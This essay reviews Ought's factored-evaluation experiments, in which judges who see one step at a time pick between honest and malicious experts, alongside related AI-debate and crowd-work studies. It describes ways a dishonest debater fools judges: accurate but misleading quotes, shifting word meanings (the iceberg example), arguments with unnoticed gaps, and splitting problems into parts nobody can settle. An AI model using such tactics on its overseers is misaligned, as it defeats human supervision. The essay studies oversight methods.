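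Ought moved to factored evaluation partly because of its experience with the trees. After a few experiments, it concluded that splitting up any task of interesting complexity took an extremely large tree. Oracles, experts who know the answers, could stand in for whole branches, but then someone had to choose which branches to leave to the ordinary participants. A good way to choose is to bring in an adversary who wins by finding a place where the splitting fails. An experiment with both an oracle and an adversary is already close to factored evaluation.

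Ought also argued that checking an answer is often easier than finding one, and gave Sudoku as its example. Each row, column and box of a finished Sudoku can be checked separately, so 27 people who each saw nine digits could check it without seeing the whole grid. An interpretation of a poem is harder to divide into parts that can be checked separately. Ought would need the new experiments to find out whether reading questions are more like the Sudoku or the poem.

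The other two reasons concern machine learning. One is that if human or machine experts can already give good answers, and there is some way to tell which answers are good, reproducing them through a huge tree of small steps is wasteful. The other is that a tree that only produces answers gives a model something to copy but no measure of how bad an imperfect copy is. For example, a model that lists nine of ten nouns and a model that lists the verbs instead both fail to match the demonstration. A judge who compares the two answers can rank the first above the second, and training can use that ranking as a reward.

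The experiments showed only how large the trees were, so the switch isn't evidence that people can't produce answers in small pieces. Ought still expected working systems to combine generation with evaluation, or to use something else that had the advantages of both.

### An honest expert, a malicious one and a judge

The new experiments recreated, on a small scale, the position of someone who has to rely on experts who know more than they do. This person, called the judge, could read at most 650 characters, or about 110 words. In one version, the question was what a reviewer in the music magazine *Pitchfork* thought of an album. Two experts read the whole review and each gave an answer. One was honest, and the other was malicious and tried to get the judge to accept a plausible but wrong answer.

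The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Each question started a new round of the same game, in which both experts answered and a different judge, under the same limits, had to decide which answer was honest, asking further questions if necessary. This continued until a judge felt able to choose without asking anything. The experts could claim anything about the text, but they couldn't misquote it or lie about where a quote came from, so comparing a few lines of the original could in principle settle every dispute.

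In a talk in June 2019, Stuhlmüller followed one such dispute down to the bottom. It concerned Project Habakkuk, a British plan from the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of ice and wood pulp. The tree looked roughly like this:

- According to the Wikipedia article, could Project Habakkuk have worked? Either "no, the approach had fundamental problems" or "yes, if military commanders had not opposed it"
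  - What is the best argument for "yes"? Answer: the television show *MythBusters* proved that people can build a boat out of pykrete
  - How strong is that argument? Either "strong" or "some claims refute it"
    - If the show's team doubted that it would work at full scale, does that refute the argument? Answer: yes
    - Did they doubt it? Either a quote about pykrete being bulletproof, or a quote saying that they built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier

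The last judge only has to compare two quotes, and the second one obviously answers the question. This establishes that the team had doubts, so the judge one level up can reject "strong", and the judge at the top has good reason to prefer "no". None of the judges has read the article. Each choice was easy once someone had asked the right question, though Stuhlmüller did not claim that these were the best questions.

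Ought told the honest expert to read the article and be as accurate as possible, but did not reward them for winning. It rewarded the malicious expert for fooling the judge, as long as anyone who read the whole article would clearly see that the answer was wrong. When the moderator asked whether the honest expert got a reward, Stuhlmüller said that rewarding them was the way to do it in the long run, but that for now Ought relied on participants to do the right thing. This setup is reasonable for testing judges, but it doesn't show whether the same rules would make a self-interested expert honest, which was their original purpose.

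### Two months without an answer

Stuhlmüller said in June that this setup had taken about six months of trial and error. He hoped for relatively conclusive evidence within a year or so, at least for limited sets of questions. By October, Ought had more than 60 people working a total of over 150 hours a week, three times the combined hours of all seven sessions in 2018.

Ought then reported that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably, even for reading questions. Its demanding standard required judges to choose the honest answer consistently, however strong the malicious expert was. A judge guessing at random would be right half the time, so a moderately good record would prove little. The October 2019 update gives no success rate, so readers can't tell whether the judges were close to reliable or barely better than chance.

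One obstacle was that many games took too long to produce a result. In what Ought called an extreme example, one tree ran for more than two months without anyone choosing an answer to the main question. By then it had 42 subquestions, and 22 people had worked on 195 assignments.

That comes to between four and five assignments per question. Three would be the minimum if an honest expert, a malicious expert and a judge each had one turn, but judges who asked subquestions presumably had to come back, or be replaced, when the answers arrived. It also comes to only about three assignments a day, so unless each one took hours, most of those two months must have gone to waiting for somebody to take the next turn. Nearly 200 assignments is a lot of work for a single top-level question, but the two months overstate how slow the method was.

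A tree can get so big because each judge can ask up to six questions. If every judge asks all six, there are six judges in the first layer below the top, 36 in the second, 216 in the third and 1,296 in the fourth. Judges will often ask fewer, but an inexperienced judge who is unsure and knows that a clever opponent is trying to trick them has good reason to ask another question.

Ought responded with a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agree to explore one path down the tree, and each yields to the other's answers everywhere else. A tree with four layers below the top then needs only five judges, instead of up to 1,555. In the Habakkuk dispute, the experts might agree that the answer depends on whether the *MythBusters* team doubted the full-sized ship. They would then go straight to those two quotes and skip the rest.

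The rule relies on the experts, who have read the whole text, unlike the judges, and know where the disagreement lies. A malicious expert has no reason to give up a branch that they could win, so the judge can probably ignore the branches they concede. But they may push for a branch on which nobody can tell who is right. Researchers have run into the same problem in debate between AI systems, where the debaters also narrow a large argument down to one small part. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater can split an easy problem into parts that are too hard for anyone to settle. Ought's quotes offer some protection, because judges can usually assess a path that ends in a few lines of text. Ought announced the rule without results, so it remained unknown whether trees finished with the right answer more often.

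### Mistakes and votes

Even skilled judges sometimes misread a question or a quote, and in a tree one careless choice can be enough for the malicious expert to win. If, for illustration, judges made the wrong choice 5 percent of the time, a tree of 43 questions would have an 89 percent chance of containing at least one mistake. Some mistakes won't affect the top answer, but the malicious expert will try to make sure they do.

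Ought's remedy was ensembling, or giving the same subtask to several people and letting them vote. If three judges each err independently 5 percent of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.7 percent of the time. The chance of at least one wrong choice among the 43 questions then falls from 89 to 27 percent, but this takes three times as much judging.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that people make errors independently. Voting works well against slips, such as overlooking the word "not", because three people seldom make the same slip on the same question. It does little about a quote that would mislead any reasonable person who hasn't seen the next paragraph, and the malicious expert's job is to find such quotes. In its next experiment, on movie reviews, Ought (2020) found that judges disagreed so widely that the outcome depended heavily on the rule for combining their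 votes.

### What a hidden text can stand for

Other researchers have since run experiments in which people judge a dispute about a text they can't properly read. A single judge follows the whole argument in these experiments, whereas Ought divided the work among many judges who each saw one step. The later experiments are still useful here because they test whether two opposed experts can help an uninformed judge at all, without also dividing the judging.

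*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) gave judges 90 seconds with the passage, along with arguments and quoted snippets for the opposing answers. The arguments didn't help. A second round of argument didn't help either, in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Debate did help in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where 19 people took turns as debaters and judges on questions about science fiction stories. The judges did significantly better with two opposed experts than with one expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Before the debates, they had rated the two answers as almost equally likely in 91 percent of cases, so they were not relying on what they already knew.

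These results make Ought's lack of early success less surprising. If a judge who sees the whole argument may not benefit from two rounds of it, judges who each see only one step will probably need very good questions.

Hiding a text also gives experts an unusual advantage, one they can remove by quoting the right line. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites earlier work describing verified quotes and privileged access to the text as a limit on what such experiments can show about debate. No single line in a textbook will close the gap between a physicist and a layperson. Stuhlmüller regarded the hidden article as a model of the real problem and wanted to move on to experts who had read an entire book, and to physicists answering questions from people who knew no physics, but Ought's judges were not yet reliable with a single article.

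### Strategies that didn't emerge

Ought had set up factored evaluation as a game. It hoped that if the rules were clear and participants found out whether they had won, good strategies for choosing questions would emerge as more people tried to win. Some interesting tactics and norms did appear, but Ought decided that this was not the most effective way to develop strategies.

Many of the methods that participants tried worked only for the game's particular rules and for *Pitchfork* reviews. Ought wanted methods that would also work on other questions, such as ones about climate policy, but the game gave participants who wanted to win no reason to look for them.

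Ought listed four ideas that it considered promising but insufficient on their own. Erol Can Akbaba proposed splitting each expert's answer into separate claims and asking for evidence for each. Liam Donovan's strategy, called Malicious Credences, had the judge ask both experts how likely each answer was to be the better one, which parts were probably misleading, and what evidence would be most useful. William Saunders and Mati Roy each suggested having both experts start by writing a complete argument in a standard layered form, so that judges would only have to check it.

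In the most radical idea, from Paul Christiano and Saunders, the judge always begins by asking the experts how to tell the better answer from the worse one, then follows the method they recommend. The judge doesn't have to think of a strategy, but the malicious expert recommends a method too, and another judge, who knows no more than the first, has to choose between them. That choice may be easier than the original question, because people can recognize a sensible method without having read the review, but it may also just move the hardest decision down a level in the tree.

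Ought's own staff, like the participants, found it difficult to devise good strategies. Ought came to believe that a few people needed to spend concentrated time on the problem, rather than "intermittent time here and there," and that a background in probability and logic helped. Working out how to split the work was apparently hard to do in short, scattered sessions. But Ought based this on watching its own game, and never compared a small group working full days with a larger group working the same total hours in scattered turns. The scattered participants also had to learn the rules, deal with an opponent and, in some cases, wait weeks to find out whether they had won, any of which could have slowed them down.

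From then on, Ought's employees would devise the strategies, and participants would only carry them out. The employees would look for strategies that should consistently pick the right answer and also work beyond reading questions. Ought recruited ten academics to review its experimental designs and planned to start again with trees one layer deep.

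## Arguments judged one step at a time

The judges in Ought's 2019 game had to think of good questions while reading almost nothing and dealing with an opponent who wanted to fool them. In January 2020 Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, an experiment that spared judges most of this work. Other people wrote a complete argument in advance, much as William Saunders and Mati Roy had suggested. A judge saw one step of it and estimated, from 0 to 100 percent, how likely that step's conclusion was to be true. The arguments had only one to five steps, so they could all be finished, and Ought could count how many verdicts were right.

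### Building a claim tree

For each argument, Ought picked a Roger Ebert movie review at random. An expert (an Ought employee who had read the whole review) wrote a claim about it that was either at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. One such claim was "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using subclaims and supporting quotes. A second expert tried to undermine each step with rebuttal quotes, but could not add any explanation.

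Below is a small claim tree of this kind. Only the top claim comes from Ought, and the rest is invented.

- The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. Rebuttal: "At heart it is an old-fashioned love story."
  - The heroine runs the ranch. Quote: "By noon she has fired the foreman." Rebuttal: "The bank still wants her brother's signature."
  - The film approves of her. Quote: "The camera can't get enough of her." Rebuttal: "In the last scene she hands the keys to her new husband."

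This tree has three steps. A judge on either of the two lower steps reads one subclaim with its quotes and says how likely the subclaim is. A judge on the top step assumes both subclaims are true and says how likely the top claim is. The top judge never learns that the heroine gives the ranch away, and the judges who do learn it don't know that the argument is about gender.

The example has depth 2. Ought also made a depth-1 version of each tree, with quotes for and against directly under the top claim, and a depth-0 version, with only the claim. Judging each step separately is the main difference from debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) had proposed training AI systems to argue against each other in short statements before a human judge, who would normally read the whole exchange.

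### From scores to a verdict

Ought used a "weakest-link" rule, counting a claim as true only if every step in its tree passed. This is reasonable when the conclusion relies on every step, although a bad argument can still have a true conclusion.

Ought decided whether a step passed by taking a chosen percentile of the judges' scores and checking whether it exceeded a threshold. If four judges give scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40, for example, the 25th percentile is 17.5, three quarters of the way from 10 to 20. The table below applies three of Ought's combinations of percentile and threshold to invented scores for the ranch tree.

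| Step | Four judges' scores | 1st percentile | 25th percentile | 50th percentile |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Top claim, given both subclaims | 60, 70, 90, 90 | 60.3 | 67.5 | 80 |
| The heroine runs the ranch | 55, 75, 85, 95 | 55.6 | 70 | 80 |
| The film approves of her | 30, 50, 80, 90 | 30.6 | 45 | 65 |
| Threshold | | 29 | 50 | 75 |
| Verdict on the claim | | True | False | False |

The judges' opinions are the same in all three columns, but the claim passes in only one. The 1st percentile is almost the same as the lowest score, so under that setting any one judge can veto a step, but only with a score of about 29 or lower. At the 50th percentile, which is the median, a step fails unless the typical judge is more than 75 percent confident.

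### What 2,722 judgments showed

Ought built trees for 51 reviews and analyzed the 49 in which at least four people had judged every step. Of these 49 claims, 24 were true and 25 were false. The depth-2 trees had 207 steps altogether, or just over four each. Participants gave 2,722 judgments, of which 826 were at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2.

The depth-0 trees tested whether people could guess the answers without evidence, and they couldn't. The median score was 50 percent for both true and false claims. When participants had to choose between true and false, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. Random guessing would produce a score that low or lower about one time in 12. So if judges did better at the other depths, they must have learned something from the quotes and subclaims.

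Ought cared most about precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, because it considered accepting a false claim worse than rejecting a true one. Recall is the share of true claims that are accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. For each depth, Ought looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80 percent.

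| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | True claims that passed | False claims that passed | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 72nd | 59 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th | 69 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st | 23 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The results for depths 0 and 1 each add up to 51 trees, although Ought says there are 49 at every depth. The extra two are presumably the trees that Ought left out of the rest of the analysis, so the three rows don't cover exactly the same claims.

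Precision rose from 0.82 at depth 1 to 0.91 at depth 2, a difference of one false claim. Eleven claims passed at each depth, of which two were false at depth 1 and one was false at depth 2. Ought said its results don't show whether the two depths differ significantly.

The depth-0 row shows how misleading these figures can be. The judges had no evidence, yet their precision was perfect, because Ought's search for the best setting found one at which only two claims passed and both happened to be true. The same search probably inflated the results for depths 1 and 2.

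### How much depended on the settings

Ought reported how the depth-2 results changed under the three settings from the ranch example.

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1st | 29 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Someone who rejected every claim without reading anything would be right about 25 of the 49 trees, an accuracy of 0.51. The setting in the last row classifies 27 correctly. Settings with both high precision and high accuracy were rare, and Ought chose its settings after seeing the data. It had set a threshold in advance, based on earlier work, but found that the experiment had changed too much for that comparison to be helpful. It would be fairer to choose the settings on one group of trees and measure accuracy on another, though with only 49 trees, both groups would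 be small.

The settings mattered so much because judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read. On most steps the average score was above 50 percent, even when the claim or subclaim was false. Some true claims got very high scores from nearly everyone, but judges never agreed as closely that a false claim was false. The experts who wrote the false claims thought them more obviously false than the judges did.

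A majority vote, which Ought had considered in 2019 as a guard against careless mistakes, would therefore have let many bad steps through. Most of the useful information came from the few suspicious judges. When Ought took the 25th percentile of the judges' scores for each step, nine trees with false claims and one with a true claim had a step below 25 percent. If a claim's truth made no difference to the scores, the chance that at least nine of those ten trees had false claims would be less than 1 percent. This is probably the best evidence that the judges could detect bad arguments, but it also comes from an exploratory analysis of data already collected.

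Ought didn't use the same number of judges for every step. A step with 12 judges has three times as many chances of getting one very low score as a step with four. If the result depends on the most suspicious judge, as it does with the 1st percentile, a true claim could fail because more people had looked at it.

### Accurate quotes for false claims

Ought reviewed the errors at the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50 to find out why verdicts were wrong. It counted nine false positives (false claims that passed) and 12 false negatives (true claims that failed), although the precision and accuracy it reported for this setting imply eight false positives.

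Many false claims relied on a quote that was accurate but misleading on its own. Ought described the problem in terms of probabilities. Let *S* be the false claim, *q* a short quote and *t* the full review. Then

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

Someone who reads only the quote should think the claim more than 60 percent likely, while someone who reads the whole review should think it less than 10 percent likely. Both are reasoning correctly from what they have read. The second expert has to correct the first reader's estimate with a 200-character rebuttal. Sometimes a 300-character quote would be enough, but in other cases the information needed is spread across the whole review, which may be 5,000 characters long.

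Odds make the gap clearer. A probability of 0.6 means odds of 3 to 2 in favor, and a probability of 0.1 means odds of 9 to 1 against, so the rest of the review must shift the odds by a factor of more than 13. Suppose it does so through four remarks, each halving the odds. A rebuttal with room for only one of them lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.43, which leaves the judge unsure about a claim that a reader of the full review would reject.

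Ought's example is a slightly simplified claim that a film features "a group of high-school activists." In the supporting quotes, the reviewer described activists as rich kids angry at their parents and the film as being about slumming brats. The reviewer meant immature adults, but a judge who saw only these phrases could easily think the activists were teenagers.

The phrases match Ignatiy Vishnevetsky's review of *The East* (2013) on Ebert's website. Anyone who reads the review from the beginning soon realizes that the group's members are not schoolchildren but an anarchist cell living in a dilapidated mansion. A former FBI agent infiltrates it, and its medic is a Stanford-trained former aid worker. The remark about the medic would fit into 200 characters and might be the best rebuttal available. But it shows only that one member is an adult, and a judge could still imagine him looking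 after a house full of teenagers.

Words can also change their meaning from one step to the next. In *Writeup*, a report on debate experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues gave an example from physics. An iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water, and the air escapes. The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg then sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement does increase if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but then it doesn't follow that the water spills over. That would follow if "the iceberg" meant the ice and the air together, but their combined displacement doesn't increase.

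Under Ought's rules, this argument could pass even if every judge was careful. One judge would check whether the displacement increases, take "the iceberg" to mean the ice, and approve. Another would assume that the displacement increases, take "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air, and agree that the water spills over. Each step is sound as its judge reads it, but no judge sees both steps, so none can notice that the two readings differ.

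Barnes and colleagues expected this problem whenever someone separates a small piece of an argument from the text around it. Their debaters had only 250 characters per argument, but their judges could look back at earlier rounds to find out what a word meant. Even so, the honest debater often couldn't expose the trick. The researchers' remedy was to let debaters question a copy of their opponent that didn't know how the argument had continued, and quote any inconsistent answers to the judge. This seemed promising in several examples. Since nobody can copy a human debater, they proposed approximations, such as having a teammate who had been out of the room answer the same question.

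### Evidence that wasn't there

Judges also missed flaws that were visible in their own step. In eight of the nine false positives, they didn't notice that part of the claim had no support.

One claim, again simplified, was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The expert supported it with four subclaims:

- The reviewer emphasizes the film's political statements about Chinese history.
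- The reviewer emphasizes its criticism of Chinese communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

The argument lacks a subclaim that the reviewer was glad about the political statement in particular, although it sounds convincing. You can be glad that a friend is moving in next door without being glad about the friend's loud dog. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history.

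The judges of the top step could see the claim and all four subclaims, so they could have noticed the gap without longer quotes or any other knowledge of the review. Ought attributed such mistakes partly to the complexity of the steps, which also played a role in eight of the nine false positives. Judges had to weigh fine points of wording and work out how the quotes and rebuttals related to each other, whereas factored cognition is supposed to produce small, easily checked pieces of work.

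The second expert couldn't help much, because a quote can contradict a claim but can't show that the argument has skipped something. The text was probably Ebert's review of the 1994 Chinese film *To Live*. It calls the new films from China exciting and "history being written," and it presents the director as standing apart from political currents. The remark about the director could have served as a rebuttal, but the judge would have had to work out how it related to the reviewer's excitement.

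Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI reported the same pattern in their physics debates, where the dishonest debater often broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were individually true. In such a claim tree, every subclaim deserves to pass, so the verdict depends on whether the judges of the top step see that the subclaims don't together establish the claim.

### True claims that failed

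The most common cause of false negatives was indirect evidence, which contributed to six of the 12. A reviewer may spend two paragraphs describing the scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word. One paragraph in Ought's data follows a character named Ruth as she deals with a racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck behind a truck spewing smoke, and has a stranger in a bar spoil the plot of her new book. No single sentence gives much evidence of whether the film is good, but the paragraph as a whole leaves a positive impression. An expert will struggle to support that impression with a few short quotes, even though the claim is true. Ought expected larger trees to help by leaving room to discuss such nuances.

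Other failures had less to do with splitting up the judging. In eight of the 12 cases, mistakes by the experts who wrote the trees contributed substantially. Some claims were vague, some quotes didn't support their claims clearly enough, and some subclaims were more specific than the evidence allowed.

In five cases the claim was not clearly true, and Ought found that in three of the nine false positives the claim was not necessarily false. So in eight of the 21 errors, the expert's answer was doubtful, and judges may have had good reason to disagree with it. Ought had tried to prevent this by asking for claims that were at least 90 percent likely to be true or false, but it recommended that several people review each claim before anyone built a tree for it.

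### How errors multiply

The weakest-link rule makes true claims harder to accept as arguments get longer. If each sound step has a 90 percent chance of passing, independently of the others, an argument with five sound steps has only a 59 percent chance (0.9<sup>5</sup>).

A false claim needs only one failed step, so longer arguments might at least seem to protect against false claims. But suppose that one of the *n* steps behind a false claim is flawed and that judges wrongly pass this step with probability *m*. Then

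- a true claim passes with probability 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>
- a false claim passes with probability *m* × 0.9<sup>*n* − 1</sup>

True claims pass 0.9/*m* times as often as false ones, however many steps there are. If *m* is 0.5, one-step arguments pass 90 percent of the time for true claims and 50 percent for false ones. With five steps, the figures are 59 and 33 percent. Adding steps therefore lowers the share of true claims that pass (recall) without raising the share of passing claims that are true (precision), unless it also makes each step easier to judge.

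Ought relied on smaller steps being easier. It hoped that trees of depth 5 would reliably settle more claims than trees of depth 2, and that judges would one day check claims about whole collections of books. If every claim in a depth-5 tree rests on three others, with quotes at the bottom, the tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 steps. If judges passed each sound step 90 percent of the time, about three in a million sound arguments would pass. For half of them to pass, judges would have to pass each sound step 99.4 percent of the time.

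These figures are somewhat too pessimistic, since one expert writes the whole tree and failures are likely to cluster in badly written trees. A lenient threshold also lets more sound steps pass. Ought's recall of 0.42 at depth 2 is about what we would expect if each sound step passed 81 percent of the time. At depth 1, where every tree had one step, only 36 percent of true claims passed, so individual steps passed much more easily at depth 2. That may be because splitting the arguments made them simpler to judge, but Ought had also lowered the threshold from 69 to 23 and changed the percentile, and the data don't show how much each change contributed.

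### Ought's own list of flaws

Ought published a long list of weaknesses along with its results and suggested how to deal with most of them.

| Problem | Ought's suggestion |
|---|---|
| The same Ought employees wrote the claims and the trees, knew the purpose of the experiment, and chose claims suited to depth 2 | Choose the claims separately from the trees |
| Experts may have argued less well for false claims than for true ones | Check the trees for systematic bias |
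| Judges of the top step at depth 2 saw up to 600 characters, but depth-1 judges saw at most 400 | Give every judge the same amount of text |
| Ought chose the settings afterward, changed the instructions slightly along the way, and collected uneven numbers of judgments | Fix more of the design in advance |
| Judges disagreed widely, perhaps because the task was unclear | Clarify the task, and perhaps start with arguments about arithmetic |
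| Many participants judged several steps of the same tree | Recruit a larger pool |
| Rebuttals consisted only of quotes | Let rebuttals make claims, with their own evidence and rebuttals |

If the experts argued less well for false claims because they were reluctant or unpracticed, the judges may have been detecting weak arguments, and a skilled liar might have fooled them. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, raters similarly found professional writers' arguments better for right answers than for wrong ones, even though the writers could earn a larger bonus for persuading judges of a wrong answer.

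Judges who had already seen another step of the same tree are a different problem for the experiment, because they knew more than a judge was supposed to. Ought tried to schedule people on different trees, asked them whether they had seen related material, and excluded their judgments if they said yes. It also made sure that nobody saw both the depth-1 and depth-2 versions of the same tree. These precautions probably removed most of the problem, but they relied on people recognizing and admitting that they had seen related material.

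To reduce the errors themselves, Ought also suggested simpler steps, deeper trees, more training and feedback for judges, and better quality control of claims, quotes and rebuttals. It tested none of these fixes and said in the write-up that it couldn't be confident they would work. Ought (2020) later said that it had finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, before the results came out. Evans (2020), in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, announced the findings on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there, Wei Dai, later asked whether this had been the last update, since the results didn't seem very conclusive and nothing more recent had turned up.

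Other researchers have tested something close to one of the remedies, letting the opponent explain what is wrong with an argument. In *Two-Turn Debate*, reading arguments and counter-arguments made little difference to judges who had quotes and limited access to the passage. When they had little reason to abstain, judges who read the arguments answered 72.2 percent of questions correctly, compared with 74.8 percent for those who did not. Debate helped more in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after they followed a debate between AI systems, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after they heard from a single AI adviser. Judges in both studies could read the complete exchange, so neither study shows whether explanations would help someone who sees only one step.

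## Controlled studies of splitting knowledge work among strangers

Ought's experiments mostly lacked a comparison group, so it is hard to say how much worse its participants did than people working normally. Research on paid crowd work fills part of the gap. Crowd workers are strangers who do small jobs for money on online marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. For larger tasks, researchers arrange these jobs in a workflow, where one person's output becomes the next person's input. The Soylent system, for example, splits copy editing into finding a passage that needs work, fixing it, and voting on the fixes, with different people at each step.

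### The same task, whole and in pieces

In *Break It Down*, Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015) compared split and unsplit work. They recruited 110 people through a crowd work vendor and gave each one kind of task: adding up a receipt, sorting lines of text, or transcribing about 30 seconds of an audiobook of Aesop's fables. Everyone did the task four times in random order, whole and in pieces, each with and without interruptions, which let the researchers compare the same person's results across conditions.

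The researchers decided how to split the work. In the whole version of the receipt task, participants saw all ten items and entered the total. In the split version, they saw one item at a time and added its price to a running total. In the sorting task, participants ordered seven lines of ten numbers each by how many odd numbers each line contained. They either dragged the lines into place or compared two lines at a time while software worked out the order. For transcription, the researchers cut the recording into five parts at natural pauses.

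Splitting made the work slower. Adding up a receipt took about 55 seconds as a single task. Cheng and colleagues report that the split version took about 42 seconds longer, but their statistical model implies about 19, so splitting made the task take between 1.3 and 1.8 times as long. Most of the extra time probably went on bookkeeping, since participants had to enter ten totals instead of one. Splitting also adds work to sorting. The researchers used quicksort, which needs between 10 and 21 comparisons for seven lines, and each comparison can mean counting the odd numbers in two lines. Someone who has the whole list can count each line once.

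Transcription took about the same time whether people got the whole recording or pieces of it. Those who got the whole recording typically started or stopped it about five times, so they were already working in pieces.

Participants also made fewer errors with the split versions in all three tasks. For receipts, the estimated share of wrong totals fell from about 10 percent to 5 percent. That estimate is imprecise, but the result for the three tasks combined is much firmer. On average, 77 percent of participants said the split version was easier. Cheng and colleagues think the extra steps may have helped by getting people to write down what they would otherwise have kept in their heads.

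This is the reverse of what happened in Ought's trees, where splitting introduced errors. The difference is that a running total contains everything the next person needs to know about the previous items, and it takes a second to read. If the receipt had included a "buy two, get the third free" offer, a person who saw one line at a time would have added the wrong price and had no way to notice.

The interruptions were addition problems that popped up eight times, about ten seconds apart, and blocked the screen until the participant solved them. Excluding the time spent on these problems, people took longer to add up a whole receipt when interrupted, but the split tasks took about as long with interruptions as without. This is encouraging for people who work in spare moments, but the evidence is weak. If interruptions affected whole and split tasks equally, a difference at least as large as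 the one Cheng and colleagues found would still occur about one time in ten.

More importantly, the interruptions lasted about seven seconds on average, and the same person resumed the work each time, so nobody had to take over from a stranger. The slowdown by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8 therefore came from following a set procedure on an easy task, with almost no catch-up time and no lost context. Handing each line of the receipt to someone new would have slowed the work further.

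### Articles by people who each saw a part

Nathan Hahn, Joseph Chang, Ji Eun Kim and Aniket Kittur built the Knowledge Accelerator to test whether crowd workers could write long answers to everyday questions, such as how to unclog a bathroom drain. According to their abstract in Neuroscience News' *Crowd Augmented Cognition*, earlier approaches depended on a few individuals to keep the big picture in mind. The researchers wanted software to build that picture from small contributions by people who each saw only part of it. Workers gathered information from the web, grouped it by topic and wrote it up, and the software passed the results from one stage to the next. This approach is very close to Ought's definition of factored cognition, except that the researchers designed the stages.

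A narrow view does the most damage during grouping. Someone who receives ten clippings out of 200 can sort them sensibly and still choose headings that don't suit the other 190. In *Alloy*, a paper on a companion system for this stage, Chang, Kittur and Hahn wrote that existing methods struggled to give workers enough context to come up with meaningful categories. They let workers sample and search the collection themselves instead of classifying whatever batch they received. Software then did part of the sorting, because having people judge every item was expensive. Ought's pointers were also meant to give workers access to more context.

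The researchers tested the system on 11 questions and had people rate its articles against existing web pages on the same topics. Carnegie Mellon University (2016), where most of the team worked, announced that the crowd's articles got higher ratings than the web pages did, except for travel sites. So people who each do a small task and see only part of the work can produce a long text that readers like. Ought never reached the point of testing this.

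The comparison measured the quality of the articles but not the hours spent on them, so it doesn't show whether splitting the work was efficient. The crowd also had an advantage over any single web page, since it could combine the best parts of several. A fairer comparison would have been with one person who had the same sources and total working time.

The questions also suited the method because their answers could be written in independent parts. An article on blocked drains can be excellent even if the person who wrote about plungers never read the part about baking soda. Bosch, where Kim worked, was extending the system to diagnosis and repair, where an answer can also consist of separate remedies. In a research argument, however, a later section often depends on exactly what an earlier one established. The weak arguments in Ought's movie review experiment tended to fail where one step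 depended on another.

### A program written one function at a time

Programs have many connections of this kind. Thomas LaToza and his colleagues spent several years testing whether strangers could write a program in pieces that took a few minutes each, and Goldhaber and Evans cited their work in the write-up of the relay. *Microtask Programming* (LaToza, Towne and colleagues, 2014) reported the first study. A 2018 paper with the same main title (LaToza, Di Lecce and colleagues) reported a test of a revised version.

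Their system, CrowdCode, divides a program into functions, named pieces of code that take inputs and return a result. A client describes the first few functions and the kinds of data they handle. The software then creates small jobs called microtasks, such as writing part of a function, listing the tests it should pass, turning one of those tests into code, or fixing a function that failed a test. A worker sees one function and descriptions of the data, but not the rest of the program. If the function needs something that doesn't exist yet, the worker describes it in plain language within the code, and the software creates a job for someone else to find or write it.

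In 2014, twelve people spent about an hour and a quarter each programming the rules of checkers. They wrote 480 lines of code and 61 tests in 14.25 person-hours. In 2018, one crowd of six and another of eight each spent five hours programming the core of a simple drawing program. The two crowds submitted 1,008 microtasks and produced 22 functions. The workers had invented 14 of these functions, and the researchers had specified the other eight.

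The 2018 version had the same ten-minute limit as Ought's relay, and CrowdCode discarded any work not submitted by then. The researchers also capped how much code a worker could add in one microtask, because in an early trial one worker had stayed on a single function for 66 minutes. The median time was under five minutes for every kind of microtask, and workers ran out of time on only about 26 of the more than 1,100 they started. Ought's relay players, by contrast, sometimes needed the full ten minutes just to read.

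A CrowdCode worker had much less to read than a participant in Ought's relay. The worker read a function's current code instead of a long record of earlier attempts, and tests showed whether the code worked. But the drawing program was fairly ordinary application code, while many of Ought's problems couldn't be programmed until somebody had a mathematical idea. CrowdCode's short times therefore don't show that its method would have made the relay succeed.

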